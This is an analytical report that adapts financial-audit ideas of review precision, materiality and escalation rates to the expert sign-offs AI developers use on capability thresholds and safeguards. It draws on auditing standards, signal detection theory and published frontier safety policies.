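# Making expert safety reviews precise when there is no numeric threshold

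## How financial auditors judge whether a review is precise enough

In financial auditing, a review's precision is the size of the smallest error it would reliably detect and lead someone to act on. If a finance director reading the quarterly sales figures would notice a $10 million mistake but not a $1 million one, the review's precision is somewhere between those amounts. Auditors care about precision because companies rely on such reviews to keep their published accounts correct, and a review that catches only enormous errors gives little protection against smaller but still large ones.

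Developers of advanced AI systems also rely on expert review. Before a release, specialists read test results and conclude that the model has not reached a dangerous level of ability, or that the protections around it are good enough. These conclusions contain no amounts, so it is hard to define a small or large error in one, or a precise review of one. Financial auditors have worked on this problem for longer, mostly with amounts of money but partly without them.

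### Reviews, materiality and expectations

A company's internal controls over financial reporting are the routines its staff use to prevent or detect errors and fraud in the accounts. Some are automated, such as software that blocks a second payment of the same invoice. In a management review control, the person responsible examines information that others prepared and follows up anything that looks wrong. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) lists common examples: comparing budgeted with actual results, comparing one period with another, and checking whether an estimate is reasonable. A manager who notices an odd figure but doesn't follow it up has not performed the control.

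In the United States, the auditors of larger public companies give an opinion on these controls as well as on the accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for that work and inspects how audit firms carry it out. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing internal control, if a high-level review is precise enough to address a given risk of misstatement by itself, the auditor need not test any other controls for that risk. If the review only shows whether lower-level controls have broken down, the auditor can at most reduce the testing of those controls.

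Auditors judge whether a review is precise enough by reference to materiality, the size or kind of misstatement that would matter to a reasonable user of the financial statements. They usually set an amount when they plan the audit, and they use the same materiality for the controls as for the accounts.

The reviewer also needs an expectation to compare each reported figure with. This is the figure they would expect to see if the accounts were right, such as last year's sales adjusted for a known price rise. If the reported figure differs from the expectation by more than a set amount, called the investigation trigger, the reviewer has to find out why. The difference may not be an error, since trade may have been better or worse than anyone foresaw.

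### Six factors

The PCAOB's staff guidance for auditors of smaller companies, *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2009), gives six factors for judging precision. The Center for Audit Quality, a policy organisation affiliated with the US accountants' professional body, later listed the same factors for management review controls in general in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*.

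The first factor is the objective of the review. A procedure meant to catch misstatements is generally more precise than one that merely identifies and explains differences. The PCAOB staff give the example of a small video game company with many bank accounts. A staff accountant reconciles the accounts with the bank's records, and every month the chief financial officer checks that the reconciliations are on time and that the open items have been resolved. Although the officer is an experienced accountant, the auditor does not expect this review to detect misstatements by itself, because its purpose is to check that the staff accountant did the work.

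Auditors also consider the level of aggregation. An analysis of revenue by location or product line is normally more precise than an analysis of the company's total, because in a total an overstatement in one place can cancel an understatement in another. Consistency of performance matters too, because if a manager skips the review in some months, it won't catch errors in those months, however large they are.

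Auditors also ask how directly the review relates to the relevant assertion. An assertion is a claim in the accounts about an item, such as that the stock in the warehouse exists, the list of debts is complete, or an investment is correctly valued. It is relevant if it could reasonably contain a material misstatement. A manager who compares this year's count of warehouse stock with last year's may well notice missing goods, but will learn almost nothing about whether the remaining goods are still worth what the company paid.

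A comparison reveals less when the expected figure is hard to predict. The PCAOB's *AS 2305* describes what makes figures predictable. It governs comparisons that auditors run, but the reasoning also applies to those run by managers. Relationships between figures are easier to predict in a stable business than in a changing one. Spending that managers can choose to bring forward or delay, such as advertising, is harder to predict than spending that depends on the volume of trade.

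The last factor is the criteria for investigation, meaning how large a difference must be to trigger an investigation and how far that trigger is from materiality. A manager who investigates only differences close to the material amount has little margin for error, and is more likely to miss something material than a manager with a lower trigger.

A second example in the PCAOB guidance combines several of the factors. The chief financial officer of a manufacturer reads a weekly payroll summary, knows the seasons and shift patterns after ten years at the company, and looks into anything odd. The auditor checks that the officer's threshold for investigating is low enough, then selects some of the differences the officer flagged and finds that the officer did investigate them. The officer can catch errors only if the summaries, which come from the company's computer system, are complete and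 accurate, so the auditor does not accept the review on its own and also tests the controls over the summaries.

No formula combines the six factors into one figure. The guidance often uses "generally" and "normally", and five of the factors show only whether precision rises or falls. The sixth, the trigger, is an amount, so a calculation can start from it.

### A worked example

Suppose materiality for a company is $5 million. The company sells in four regions, and each quarter a manager compares every region's recorded revenue with its budget and investigates any difference above $3 million. This review may not be precise enough, because errors below $3 million in two or more regions could add up to more than $5 million without being investigated.

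The review is not precise enough, even if the manager performs it faithfully every quarter. Each region's revenue can be wrong by $3 million without triggering an investigation. If two regions are overstated by that much, the company's revenue is overstated by $6 million, which already exceeds the material amount of $5 million. If all four are, the total reaches $12 million, and the manager has still investigated nothing.

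The real position is somewhat worse, because the budget will not be exactly right either. Say that a region's true sales come in $2 million under budget and somebody has overstated them by $5 million. The recorded figure then sits only $3 million above budget, and the manager passes it. The largest error that can hide in one region is therefore the trigger plus the amount by which the expectation may be off, and for the company it is that sum times the number of regions:

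largest hidden error = number of regions × (trigger + error in the expectation)

| Trigger per region | Expectation may be off by | Largest hidden error per region | All four regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | nothing | $3 million | $12 million |
| $3 million | $2 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| $1 million | nothing | $1 million | $4 million |
| $1 million | $2 million | $3 million | $12 million |
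| $0.75 million | $0.25 million | $1 million | $4 million |

Lowering the trigger to $1 million makes the review precise enough if the budget predicts true sales very closely. If true sales often miss the budget by $2 million, the lower trigger still leaves $12 million of possible error. It will also flag differences quarter after quarter when nothing is misstated, and the manager will get used to explaining them away. In that case it is better to improve the expectation, which the manager could build from last year's sales in each region, the price changes since then, the volume shipped and the mix of products. If that reduces the ordinary gap to $250,000, a trigger of $750,000 becomes workable, and the worst case falls to $4 million. The PCAOB standard likewise states that as an expectation becomes more precise, the range of expected differences narrows, and a significant difference is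 more likely to be a misstatement.

Another option is to break the figures down further. This separates errors that would otherwise cancel out, and it often allows more precise expectations, but the trigger has to be lowered too. If forty shops were reviewed one by one with the $3 million trigger, errors totaling as much as $120 million could get through.

The arithmetic assumes the worst case, in which all four errors go in the same direction. Unrelated errors would seldom do so, and some would offset each other, but errors in accounts often have a common cause, such as a misread contract rule that every region applies or pressure from head office to reach a sales target. Someone who knows the trigger can also deliberately stay just under it. The PCAOB tells auditors who set a trigger for their own comparisons to consider that misstatements might add up to an unacceptable amount, including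 misstatements in other accounts. On that reasoning, even the $4 million in the last row of the table leaves little margin, since only $1 million remains for everything else that may be wrong in the company's books.

Erica Williams, as chair of the PCAOB, said its staff had seen auditors use expectations that were too loose, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures*. She said staff had also seen auditors set no amount above which they would investigate a difference.

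### Where finance has no number

The example took the $5 million for granted. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, has long warned against judging materiality by such a figure alone. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) opens with a company whose misstatements together raise net income by 4%. Management and the auditor call this immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%, a common rule of thumb. The SEC's staff reply that a percentage is acceptable only as a first step, so management and the auditor may not assume the misstatements are immaterial. A misstatement is material if it probably would have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report, and this depends on the circumstances as well as the size.

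The staff then list circumstances in which a small misstatement may well be material. It may turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, make the company appear to comply with the terms of a loan, raise the managers' bonuses, or conceal an unlawful transaction. A $100,000 error that turns a loss of $50,000 into a profit of $50,000 can matter more than a $3 million error in a company that earns hundreds of millions. The staff also say that if revenue is materially overstated, the accounts are still materially misstated even when an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit correct. And they expect investors to care if managers misstate earnings by just less than a percentage threshold, which a known threshold encourages them to do.

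The bulletin is staff guidance, not a formal rule, but experts at a 2024 meeting of the SEC's investor advisory committee saw no need to change it, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024). The bulletin makes it harder to state a review's precision as an amount. The manager with four regions can say "I would catch anything over $1 million", but she cannot say in dollars whether she would catch the $100,000 error that turns a loss into a profit, because that depends on whether she is looking for that kind of error.

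Reviews of accounting estimates raise a different difficulty, because many figures in a set of accounts depend on forecasts. Goodwill, for example, is the part of the price of an acquired business that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets, and a company has to write it down if the business turns out to be worth less. To check, the company's staff forecast the cash that the business will produce and convert it to a present value with a discount rate, an annual percentage that reflects risk and the delay in getting the money. In the simplest version of the calculation, the value is next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a cash flow of $10 million and growth of 2%, raising the discount rate from 9% to 10% lowers the value of the business from about $143 million to $125 million.

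Changing the discount rate by one percentage point changed the value by $18 million. To hold the value within $5 million, the reviewer would have to be sure of the rate to about a quarter of a point, and two competent people could easily differ by more than that. The accounts contain an exact figure and the auditor has an exact materiality threshold, but the reviewer still has to judge whether 9% is reasonable, and a variance report can't settle that. The Center for Audit Quality directs auditors to the assumptions that affect the result most, depart from past patterns, or are most open to bias. It also suggests comparing earlier estimates with what later happened and checking that the forecast agrees with the company's own operating plans. These checks are sensible, but they don't establish the smallest error the review could detect.

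Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt interviewed the people who do these reviews. The Center for Audit Quality and a research foundation for financial executives commissioned the study, which concentrates on reviews that rest on subjective judgment. Between April 2018 and October 2019, the researchers held 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies, covering three review controls at each company. They held eight more with the companies' auditors, without management present. One of their standard questions was how the people performing a control decide what level of precision they want and what level they achieve.

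The answers were mostly about paperwork. The researchers report that PCAOB inspections had led auditors to conclude that they must document the precision of every significant judgment in a review. If the company did not supply the record, the auditors felt they had to write one, because an inspector would take a missing record to mean that the judgment had not happened. Company staff described a spiral in which more detail about a subjective judgment prompts more questions, which call for more detail. They doubted that any of this improved the judgments. Fogarty and colleagues largely agree. Initials on a document, they write, are evidence that the reviewer saw it, but not of the review's quality. They also report that auditors put little weight on a company's general culture of control, partly because its precision is so hard to measure.

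The researchers suggest that auditors sit in on the meetings where managers argue over the assumptions, but warn that managers might meet beforehand to settle what to say. They also recommend having several people review the most subjective judgments, and checking that the growth rate in the goodwill test matches the one the same managers use in their budget. These steps may well improve a review, but the study does not measure how much smaller an error the review would then catch.

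The study has limits. Its eight companies volunteered, the people who complained about documentation were the people who pay for it, and the researchers interviewed no inspectors. The inspectors' view appears in the PCAOB's *Staff Preview 2022 Inspection Observations*, where staff call testing whether reviews are precise enough "a continuing challenge for many firms". The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives examples. In one, the auditors did not evaluate the steps the reviewer took to judge whether the assumptions used to value some securities were reasonable. In another, the auditors made the same omission for forecasts of revenue growth and costs in an impairment test. Findings against the four largest audit firms fell sharply in the 2025 inspection cycle, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*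 (2026), but that count covers deficiencies of every kind and does not show whether this one has become rarer.

The inspectors and the companies disagree less than it seems, since both hold that a signature proves very little. The Center for Audit Quality told auditors the same in 2013. The inspectors fault auditors who never looked at how the reviewer reasoned, while the companies object to being asked for ever longer descriptions of that reasoning. Even a long description is weak evidence of whether the reviewer would have caught a wrong assumption. Finding that out requires testing the reviewer's performance.

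### Two sign-offs in AI development

Reviews at AI companies are much more like the goodwill case than the regional sales case. The two most important safety conclusions each end in a sign-off, which is a reviewer's recorded decision to accept the conclusion.

The first conclusion is "no capability threshold reached". A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed, such as the ability to give someone with little training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developers write their own descriptions of these levels, and the wording varies. The second conclusion is "safeguards adequate". Safeguards are the measures that keep a capable model from causing severe harm, such as misuse filters, access limits, and security against theft of the model. The second conclusion matters most when a developer cannot reach the first,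 because the case for release then depends on the safeguards.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, technical staff run the tests and write up the evidence, and someone more senior decides. Under the 2025 versions of their policies, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, while at OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership decided. An accountant would call this arrangement a management review control, in which a responsible person examines what others prepared and sends back what looks wrong.

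Safety reviews have no equivalent of the accountant's $5 million threshold. Financial errors are all measured in money, so the manager can add up four regional errors and compare the total with the material amount. A badly designed biology test and an overlooked gap in a misuse filter have no common unit, so a reviewer can't add them up. The size of a flaw is also a poor guide to its importance. Ten faulty questions in a test may not change the conclusion, while one wrong setting that kept the model from using its tools could reverse it.

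Someone could still put a price on the harm, as insurers do with other disasters. But to use that price as a materiality threshold, the reviewer would have to know how much each flaw in the evidence raises the chance of the harm, and judging that chance from the evidence is much of what the review was supposed to do.

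## What precision means when the conclusion is not a number

Reviewers who have no unit for measuring an error can often still say which of two situations is worse. For example, they can tell that a model that speeds up AI research a little is further from a dangerous level than one that speeds it up a lot, without quantifying the harm. An ordered list of situations can therefore serve much of the purpose that the amount of error serves in an audit.

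### A fictional sign-off

Larkfield is a fictional AI developer that has just finished training a model. Under its policy, any model that could double the pace of AI progress needs stronger safeguards before release. The technical staff tested the model on research and engineering tasks, asked twenty of the company's researchers how much it speeds up their work, and plotted how fast the company's recent models have improved. A panel of three senior people reads these results and either signs the sentence "This model could not double the pace of AI progress" or escalates. To escalate, the panel refuses to approve and either asks for more evidence or refers the matter to someone higher up.

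The threshold resembles a threshold for automated research and development in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One way to meet Anthropic's threshold is for the rate of AI progress to double, plausibly due in large part to automated research. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years otherwise would. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of models by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily meet this condition, because it may not double the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after readers noticed that the earlier wording could refer to either progress or productivity.

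The evidence in Larkfield's file is realistic too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic based a similar conclusion about its model Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic wrote that a later model, Claude Opus 5, "does not cross the automated AI R&D capability threshold".

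### Precision as a rate of escalation

Suppose Larkfield's model is in one of three states. It is far below the threshold if it would speed up AI progress by a factor of less than 1.5, near the threshold if the factor is at least 1.5 but less than 2, and past it if the factor is 2 or more. The panel sees only the file and doesn't know the state. If it reviewed many such files for each state, it would escalate some share of them, and a competent panel would escalate a larger share in the worse states.

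Counting up from far below, a review is precise to the first state in which it escalates reliably, provided it also escalates reliably in every worse state. "Reliably" has to mean some chosen rate, and 90% is reasonable. The table gives invented escalation rates for four panels.

| Panel | Far below | Near | Past | Precise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5% | 30% | 90% | past |
| Sharp | 5% | 90% | 99% | near |
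| Weak | 5% | 30% | 50% | no state |
| Alarmed | 90% | 90% | 90% | far below, on paper |

The sharp panel is more precise than the sound panel because it reliably acts on a smaller departure from "far below." Similarly, a manager who catches errors as small as $1 million has a more precise review than one who catches only errors of $3 million or more.

This report builds its definition from measurement theory and signal detection theory, not from an auditing standard or any AI developer's policy. The definition most resembles the way engineers rate inspections of aircraft for cracks. AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*, a chapter of a handbook on damage-tolerant design, explains the method. Inspectors examine parts with cracks of known size. Engineers record which cracks the inspectors find and fit a curve of the probability of detection against crack size. The size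 at which the probability reaches 0.90 is called a90. Because the curve is based on a limited number of parts, engineers also use a more cautious figure, a90/95, the upper 95% confidence bound on a90.

Biologists do something similar with tests that only show whether a microbe is present. Uhlig and Gowik (2018) plot the probability of detection against the level of contamination and set the detection limit where the curve reaches 50% or 95%. The required detection rate is a convention in their field too, so anyone who reports a review's precision should also report the rate.

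The history of crack inspection also gives a reason to keep the list of states short. In the 1970s engineers tried to estimate a separate detection rate for each small range of crack sizes. According to AFGROW, they gave up because the method needed very large numbers of cracked specimens. Fitting a curve solved this problem because results at one size could inform the estimate at another. Larkfield has no such curve unless it assumes one, so each state it adds needs its own set of test files whose true state is known.

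### Suspicion and sensitivity

The alarmed panel shows that the definition is flawed. It escalates nine files in ten wherever the model stands relative to the threshold, so it counts as precise even to "far below", although its decisions carry no information about the model. A statement of precision is therefore incomplete without the escalation rate for models far below the threshold, because a high rate there makes the label meaningless.

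Signal detection theory deals with this by separating how well an observer can tell two situations apart from how readily the observer raises the alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, applies the theory to checking for errors. It uses two measures:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, which for Larkfield is how often the panel escalates a model that is past the threshold. F is the false-alarm rate, which is how often it escalates a model that is not. The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A high d′ means the panel is good at telling the two groups of models apart. A high c means it requires a lot of evidence before it escalates.

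To use the formulas, Larkfield has to merge "far below" and "near" into a single group, "not past". *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) does the same in a study of an AI system that grades damaged buildings green, yellow or red. The study counts a red grade for a red building as a hit and a red grade for any other building as a false alarm. If four in five of the models in Larkfield's merged group are far below, the sound and weak panels both have a false-alarm rate of 10%. The sound panel's d′ is then 2.56 and its c is 0, while the weak panel's d′ is 1.28 and its c is 0.64.

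The weak panel could meet the standard of catching 90% of true crossings by becoming more suspicious, without getting any better at reading the evidence. Its d′ would be unchanged, and it would escalate half of all the models that had not crossed. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out, a test that scores only hits rewards a panel for being more suspicious.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, records whether the overseer named the criterion that the recommendation violated, which it calls a right-reason hit. It records this separately because rejecting 99% of wrong recommendations is less impressive when the overseer also rejects 58% of the correct ones. If Larkfield's panel escalates a model past the threshold because of a formatting mistake in the survey, it has made the right decision by luck, and it may well approve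 the next such file once staff fix the formatting.

How suspicious the panel ought to be depends on what is at stake. In the theory, an observer should raise the alarm once the evidence is at least β times as likely under "past" as under "not past", where

β = (odds that the model is not past) × (stake if it is not past ÷ stake if it is)

The first stake is the difference in value between approving and escalating a model that has not crossed, and the second is the same difference for a model that has. With a 10% chance of a crossing, the odds against it are 9 to 1. If a wrong approval matters nine times as much as a needless escalation, β is 1, and the panel should escalate whenever the evidence fits a crossing at least as well as the harmless explanation. If a wrong approval matters ninety times as much, β falls to 0.1, and the panel should escalate even when the evidence fits the harmless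 explanation up to ten times better, which few panels would do by instinct.

### What an approval is worth

Escalation rates also determine how much a panel's approval should change anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose that in 1,000 files like Larkfield's, 100 of the models are past the threshold. The sound panel escalates 90 of those 100 and wrongly approves 10. Of the other 900, it escalates 90 and approves 810. Ten of its 820 approvals are therefore wrong, so its approval lowers the probability that a model is past the threshold from 10% to about 1.2%.

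The weak panel approves 50 of the 100 and the same 810 of the others, so its approval lowers the probability only to about 5.8% (50 out of 860). The two written sign-offs are identical, and the panels would approve nearly the same number of models, but the weak panel's approval leaves almost five times as much risk.

| Share of true crossings caught | Probability after approval, starting from 10% | Probability after approval, starting from 50% |
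|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |

Every row assumes that the panel escalates 10% of harmless models. In the last row, it escalates dangerous models equally often, so its approval doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous.

Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* reports a similar result for cracks. An inspection still misses about one in ten flaws of the size it "reliably" detects, so a single inspection may make a catastrophic failure only about ten times less likely. A second inspection helps as much as the first only if it doesn't miss the same flaws. Two panels that read the same misleading survey will tend to miss the same crossing.

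The right-hand column applies to some real decisions. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. A developer in that position can't assume a 10% chance of a crossing. If the chance is closer to 50%, it is still 10% after a panel as good as the sound one approves.

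Approval also doesn't show how close a model is to the threshold. With the proportions used so far (72% of models far below the threshold, 18% near it and 10% past it), about 15% of the models that the sound panel approves are near the threshold. Under 3% of those the sharp panel approves are near it, but the sharp panel escalates 22% of the models that have not crossed. Larkfield might accept those escalations if its next model will be much stronger and it wants early warning.

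### Resolution, repeatability, accuracy and confidence

In ordinary speech, "precise" can refer to several other qualities, and specialists use the word in still other ways. In measurement, precision is mostly about whether repeated measurements agree. A guide to measurement terms by the geoanalysts' association IAG lists repeatability and reproducibility under precision. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the online edition of the international vocabulary of measurement, has separate entries for accuracy and precision. The auditors' meaning is closer to what a laboratory calls a detection limit.

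**Resolution** is the set of states that a review can tell apart. The sharp panel is more precise than the sound panel, but it escalates 90% of near cases and 99% of past ones, so its decision does little to distinguish the two. The sound panel distinguishes them much better, escalating 30% of near cases and 90% of past ones. Larkfield should ask the panel to name the state as well as to sign or escalate if it plans extra monitoring for a model near the threshold and a halt for one past it.

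**Accuracy** is the share of decisions that are right, and it depends heavily on which cases come up. A panel that approves everything is right about 900 of the 1,000 files, so it is 90% accurate, yet it never catches a crossing. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) shows why error rates for difficult cases should be reported separately. It evaluates software that confirms, during gallbladder surgery, that the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to cut safely. The standard rule gave false confirmations in 8 of the 39 cases where experts disagreed, or about 21%. A stricter rule gave 7 false confirmations in 238 cases overall and 2 in the 39 disputed ones. An average over mostly easy files would likewise make Larkfield's panel look better than it is on difficult ones, as would a set of "past" files in which every model speeds up progress tenfold.

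**Repeatability**, as the word applies to reviews, is whether a second panel would reach the same decision from the same file without knowing what the first had decided. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which two panels agree, but when nearly every file gets approved, panels agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

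κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when the panels always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Suppose two panels review the same 50 files. They agree to approve 36 and to escalate 4. They disagree on the other 10, with each panel escalating 5 that the other approves.

| | Second panel approves | Second panel escalates | Total |
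|---|---|---|---|
| First panel approves | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| First panel escalates | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 41 | 9 | 50 |

The two panels agree on 40 of 50 files, or 80%. Each panel approves 82% of files and escalates 18%. Two panels deciding at random at those rates would agree 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 = 70.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.800 − 0.705) ÷ (1 − 0.705), or about 0.32. It is low because the second panel escalates only 4 of the 9 files that the first panel escalates. If both panels had approved 20 files, both had escalated another 20, and each had escalated 5 of the remaining 10 that the other approved, agreement would still have been 80%, but kappa would have been 0.60. Kappa depends on how common escalation is, so it makes sense to publish the whole table beside it.

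High agreement does not prove accuracy. Two panels might approve every model past the threshold and escalate all the rest, perhaps because both misread the same chart. They would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but every decision would be wrong. Disagreement is better evidence of error. If each file has one right decision, at least one panel is wrong in each of the ten split cases, so between them they have made at least ten errors.

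*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example that relies on agreement in this way. It is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, for an AI system that helps evaluate bids for contracts. The AI and human reviewers disagreed in 2.8% of cases, below a preset limit of 5%, and the safety case concludes that the AI adds no decision risk beyond the variability among human reviewers. That would follow if the human decisions were right, but if the humans overrate a certain kind of bid, an AI that overrates it too will agree with them.

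Real second panels are rare in AI safety, but METR has acted as one. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff read a private version of Anthropic's August report and much other confidential data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. So METR could have signed "the risk is low", but probably not "the threshold has not been reached". METR and Anthropic could differ on this without either being careless. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

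**Confidence** is how sure somebody is, and it matters who is sure and of what. Reviewers may be unsure of their conclusion. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, it said that it was uncertain but thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. A panel can also be 99% sure and wrong, and if it is equally sure of every file, nobody can use its confidence to pick out the bad approvals. Statistical confidence in an escalation rate is separate. The stricter surgical rule failed in 2 of 39 disputed cases, about 5%, but with so few cases the study's upper bound on the true rate is about 15%. A panel's precision needs the same kind of bound, for the same reason that engineers use a90/95.

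### Whether ordered states bring the numbers back

Someone could object that if reviewers can place models on a numeric scale, they had a numeric threshold all along. Larkfield's states have boundaries at 1.5 and 2, and the escalation rates are percentages.

The percentages count the panel's decisions and don't measure how dangerous a model is. The states have an order, which is weaker than a scale with a unit. The international vocabulary of measurement, JCGM (2012), classes Rockwell C hardness, a standard rating for steel, as an ordinal quantity. The ratings put steels in order, but they have no unit, so adding the ratings of two soft steels doesn't give the rating of a hard one. Specialists dispute whether an order is enough to make a property quantitative, and the draft of the vocabulary's next edition, JCGM (2023), calls the issue controversial. The objector may therefore be right about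 the word "quantitative", but a reviewer needs to know which arithmetic is legitimate. Two findings of "near" don't add up to "past", and the step from far below to near need not equal the step from near to past.

The boundaries at 1.5 and 2 are there because Larkfield's threshold happens to mention a rate, and even that rate is hard to observe. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3, which overlaps all three of Larkfield's states. Other thresholds, such as the one for biological weapons, contain no rate. Reviewers could still describe a model that adds nothing to a textbook, one that helps someone with little training through some steps but not others, and one that gets such a person through every step. They could also rank safeguards by the least skilled attacker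 who can defeat them.

A more serious difficulty is that some models can't be ranked against each other. One may be excellent at engineering but have poor research ideas, and another the reverse, and the panel may be unable to tell which is nearer to doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic's threshold has a version of this problem, because a model can also meet it by being able to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. A model might be near the threshold on one route and far below it on the other. Since either route is enough, the panel can rank models separately on each and give a model the worse of its two states. That rule doesn't suit a danger that requires several abilities at once, because the panel would raise the alarm over a model that has only one of them. For such a danger, somebody has to write down which combinations of abilities count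 as near.

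## Written decision criteria for capability and safeguard judgments

A panel can sort models into ordered states only if written decision criteria define what separates one state from the next. A decision criterion is a condition, written before the review, that ties a finding to a decision. Under Larkfield's criterion, any model that could double the pace of AI progress needs stronger safeguards. If two panels interpret that criterion differently, they can reach opposite decisions from the same file, and more testing of the model won't resolve their disagreement.

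### The parts of a criterion

A criterion for a dangerous capability has up to six parts. Four of them are an actor whom the model might help, a baseline to compare that help with, a harm, and a degree word such as "significantly" that sets how much help counts. The other two are procedural. They are the evidence that reviewers may use and a default rule for what to decide when that evidence doesn't settle the question.

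OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High threshold for biological and chemical capability. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novices could have done without the model. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar threshold for weapons that are not novel.

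| Part | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, non-novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | anyone with a basic relevant technical background | individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree |
| Baseline | unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | none in the wording |
| Harm | creating a known threat | making or obtaining a weapon with potential for catastrophic damage, and deploying it |
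| Degree word | "meaningful" | "significantly" |
| Evidence | test results and "holistic judgment" | tests and any other evidence the company considered |
| Default rule | none in the wording | none in the wording |

A model could cross one threshold and not the other, even though the two look alike. A model that helps novices produce a known agent but is no help in spreading it has reached OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Anthropic's.

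OpenAI's fixed baseline year prevents reviewers from overlooking small increases that add up across models. Suppose each new model raises the share of novices who succeed at some task by five percentage points. A reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor may never see a meaningful increase, even though the share has risen by thirty points after six models.

The degree word is much harder to fix. Suppose 5 in 100 novices succeed with the tools of 2021 and 15 in 100 succeed with the model. Two reviewers can agree on these numbers, read the criterion faithfully, and still reach different conclusions. One calls the help meaningful because the success rate has tripled. The other says the model doesn't "enable" novices to do anything because 85 in 100 still fail.

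### "Sufficiently minimize"

Once a model reaches High, OpenAI will release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. By severe harm it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But OpenAI sets no numeric limit on the acceptable probability of that harm, so two reviewers can both sign even if one would accept a chance of one in a thousand and the other only one in a hundred thousand.

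OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can find that it is confident in the safeguards and recommend release, ask for further evaluation of them, or find them insufficient and propose other safeguards or conditions. Because the group has to be confident before it recommends release, the burden is on showing that the safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and the framework also directs the group to keep any further demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

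The two judgments use different baselines. The capability judgment compares the model with the tools available in 2021. For safeguards, the group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. A rival's release could therefore make previously insufficient safeguards sufficient, with no change to OpenAI's model.

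On capability, the group can decide that a model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate a possible crossing, but the decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", for example about how sound the tests were. Reviewers need this freedom to discount a badly designed test, but it also lets them discount an unwelcome result from a good one, and an outsider can't tell from the wording which happened. A simple fix would be to require the group to record which result it set aside, why, and whether it would have given the same reason had the result pointed the other way.

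### Acceptable risk under European rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its Tier 2 repeats the High threshold for novices and known weapons almost word for word, but the scale of harm it addresses is much smaller. The risks in scope include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A reviewer who applies a judgment from one document to the other has to check which scale of harm the judgment was about.

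The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains some of the vocabulary. Developers who sign it agree to define measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. They must also justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for possible errors. But developers write the tiers themselves, so the Code mostly governs the form of the criteria.

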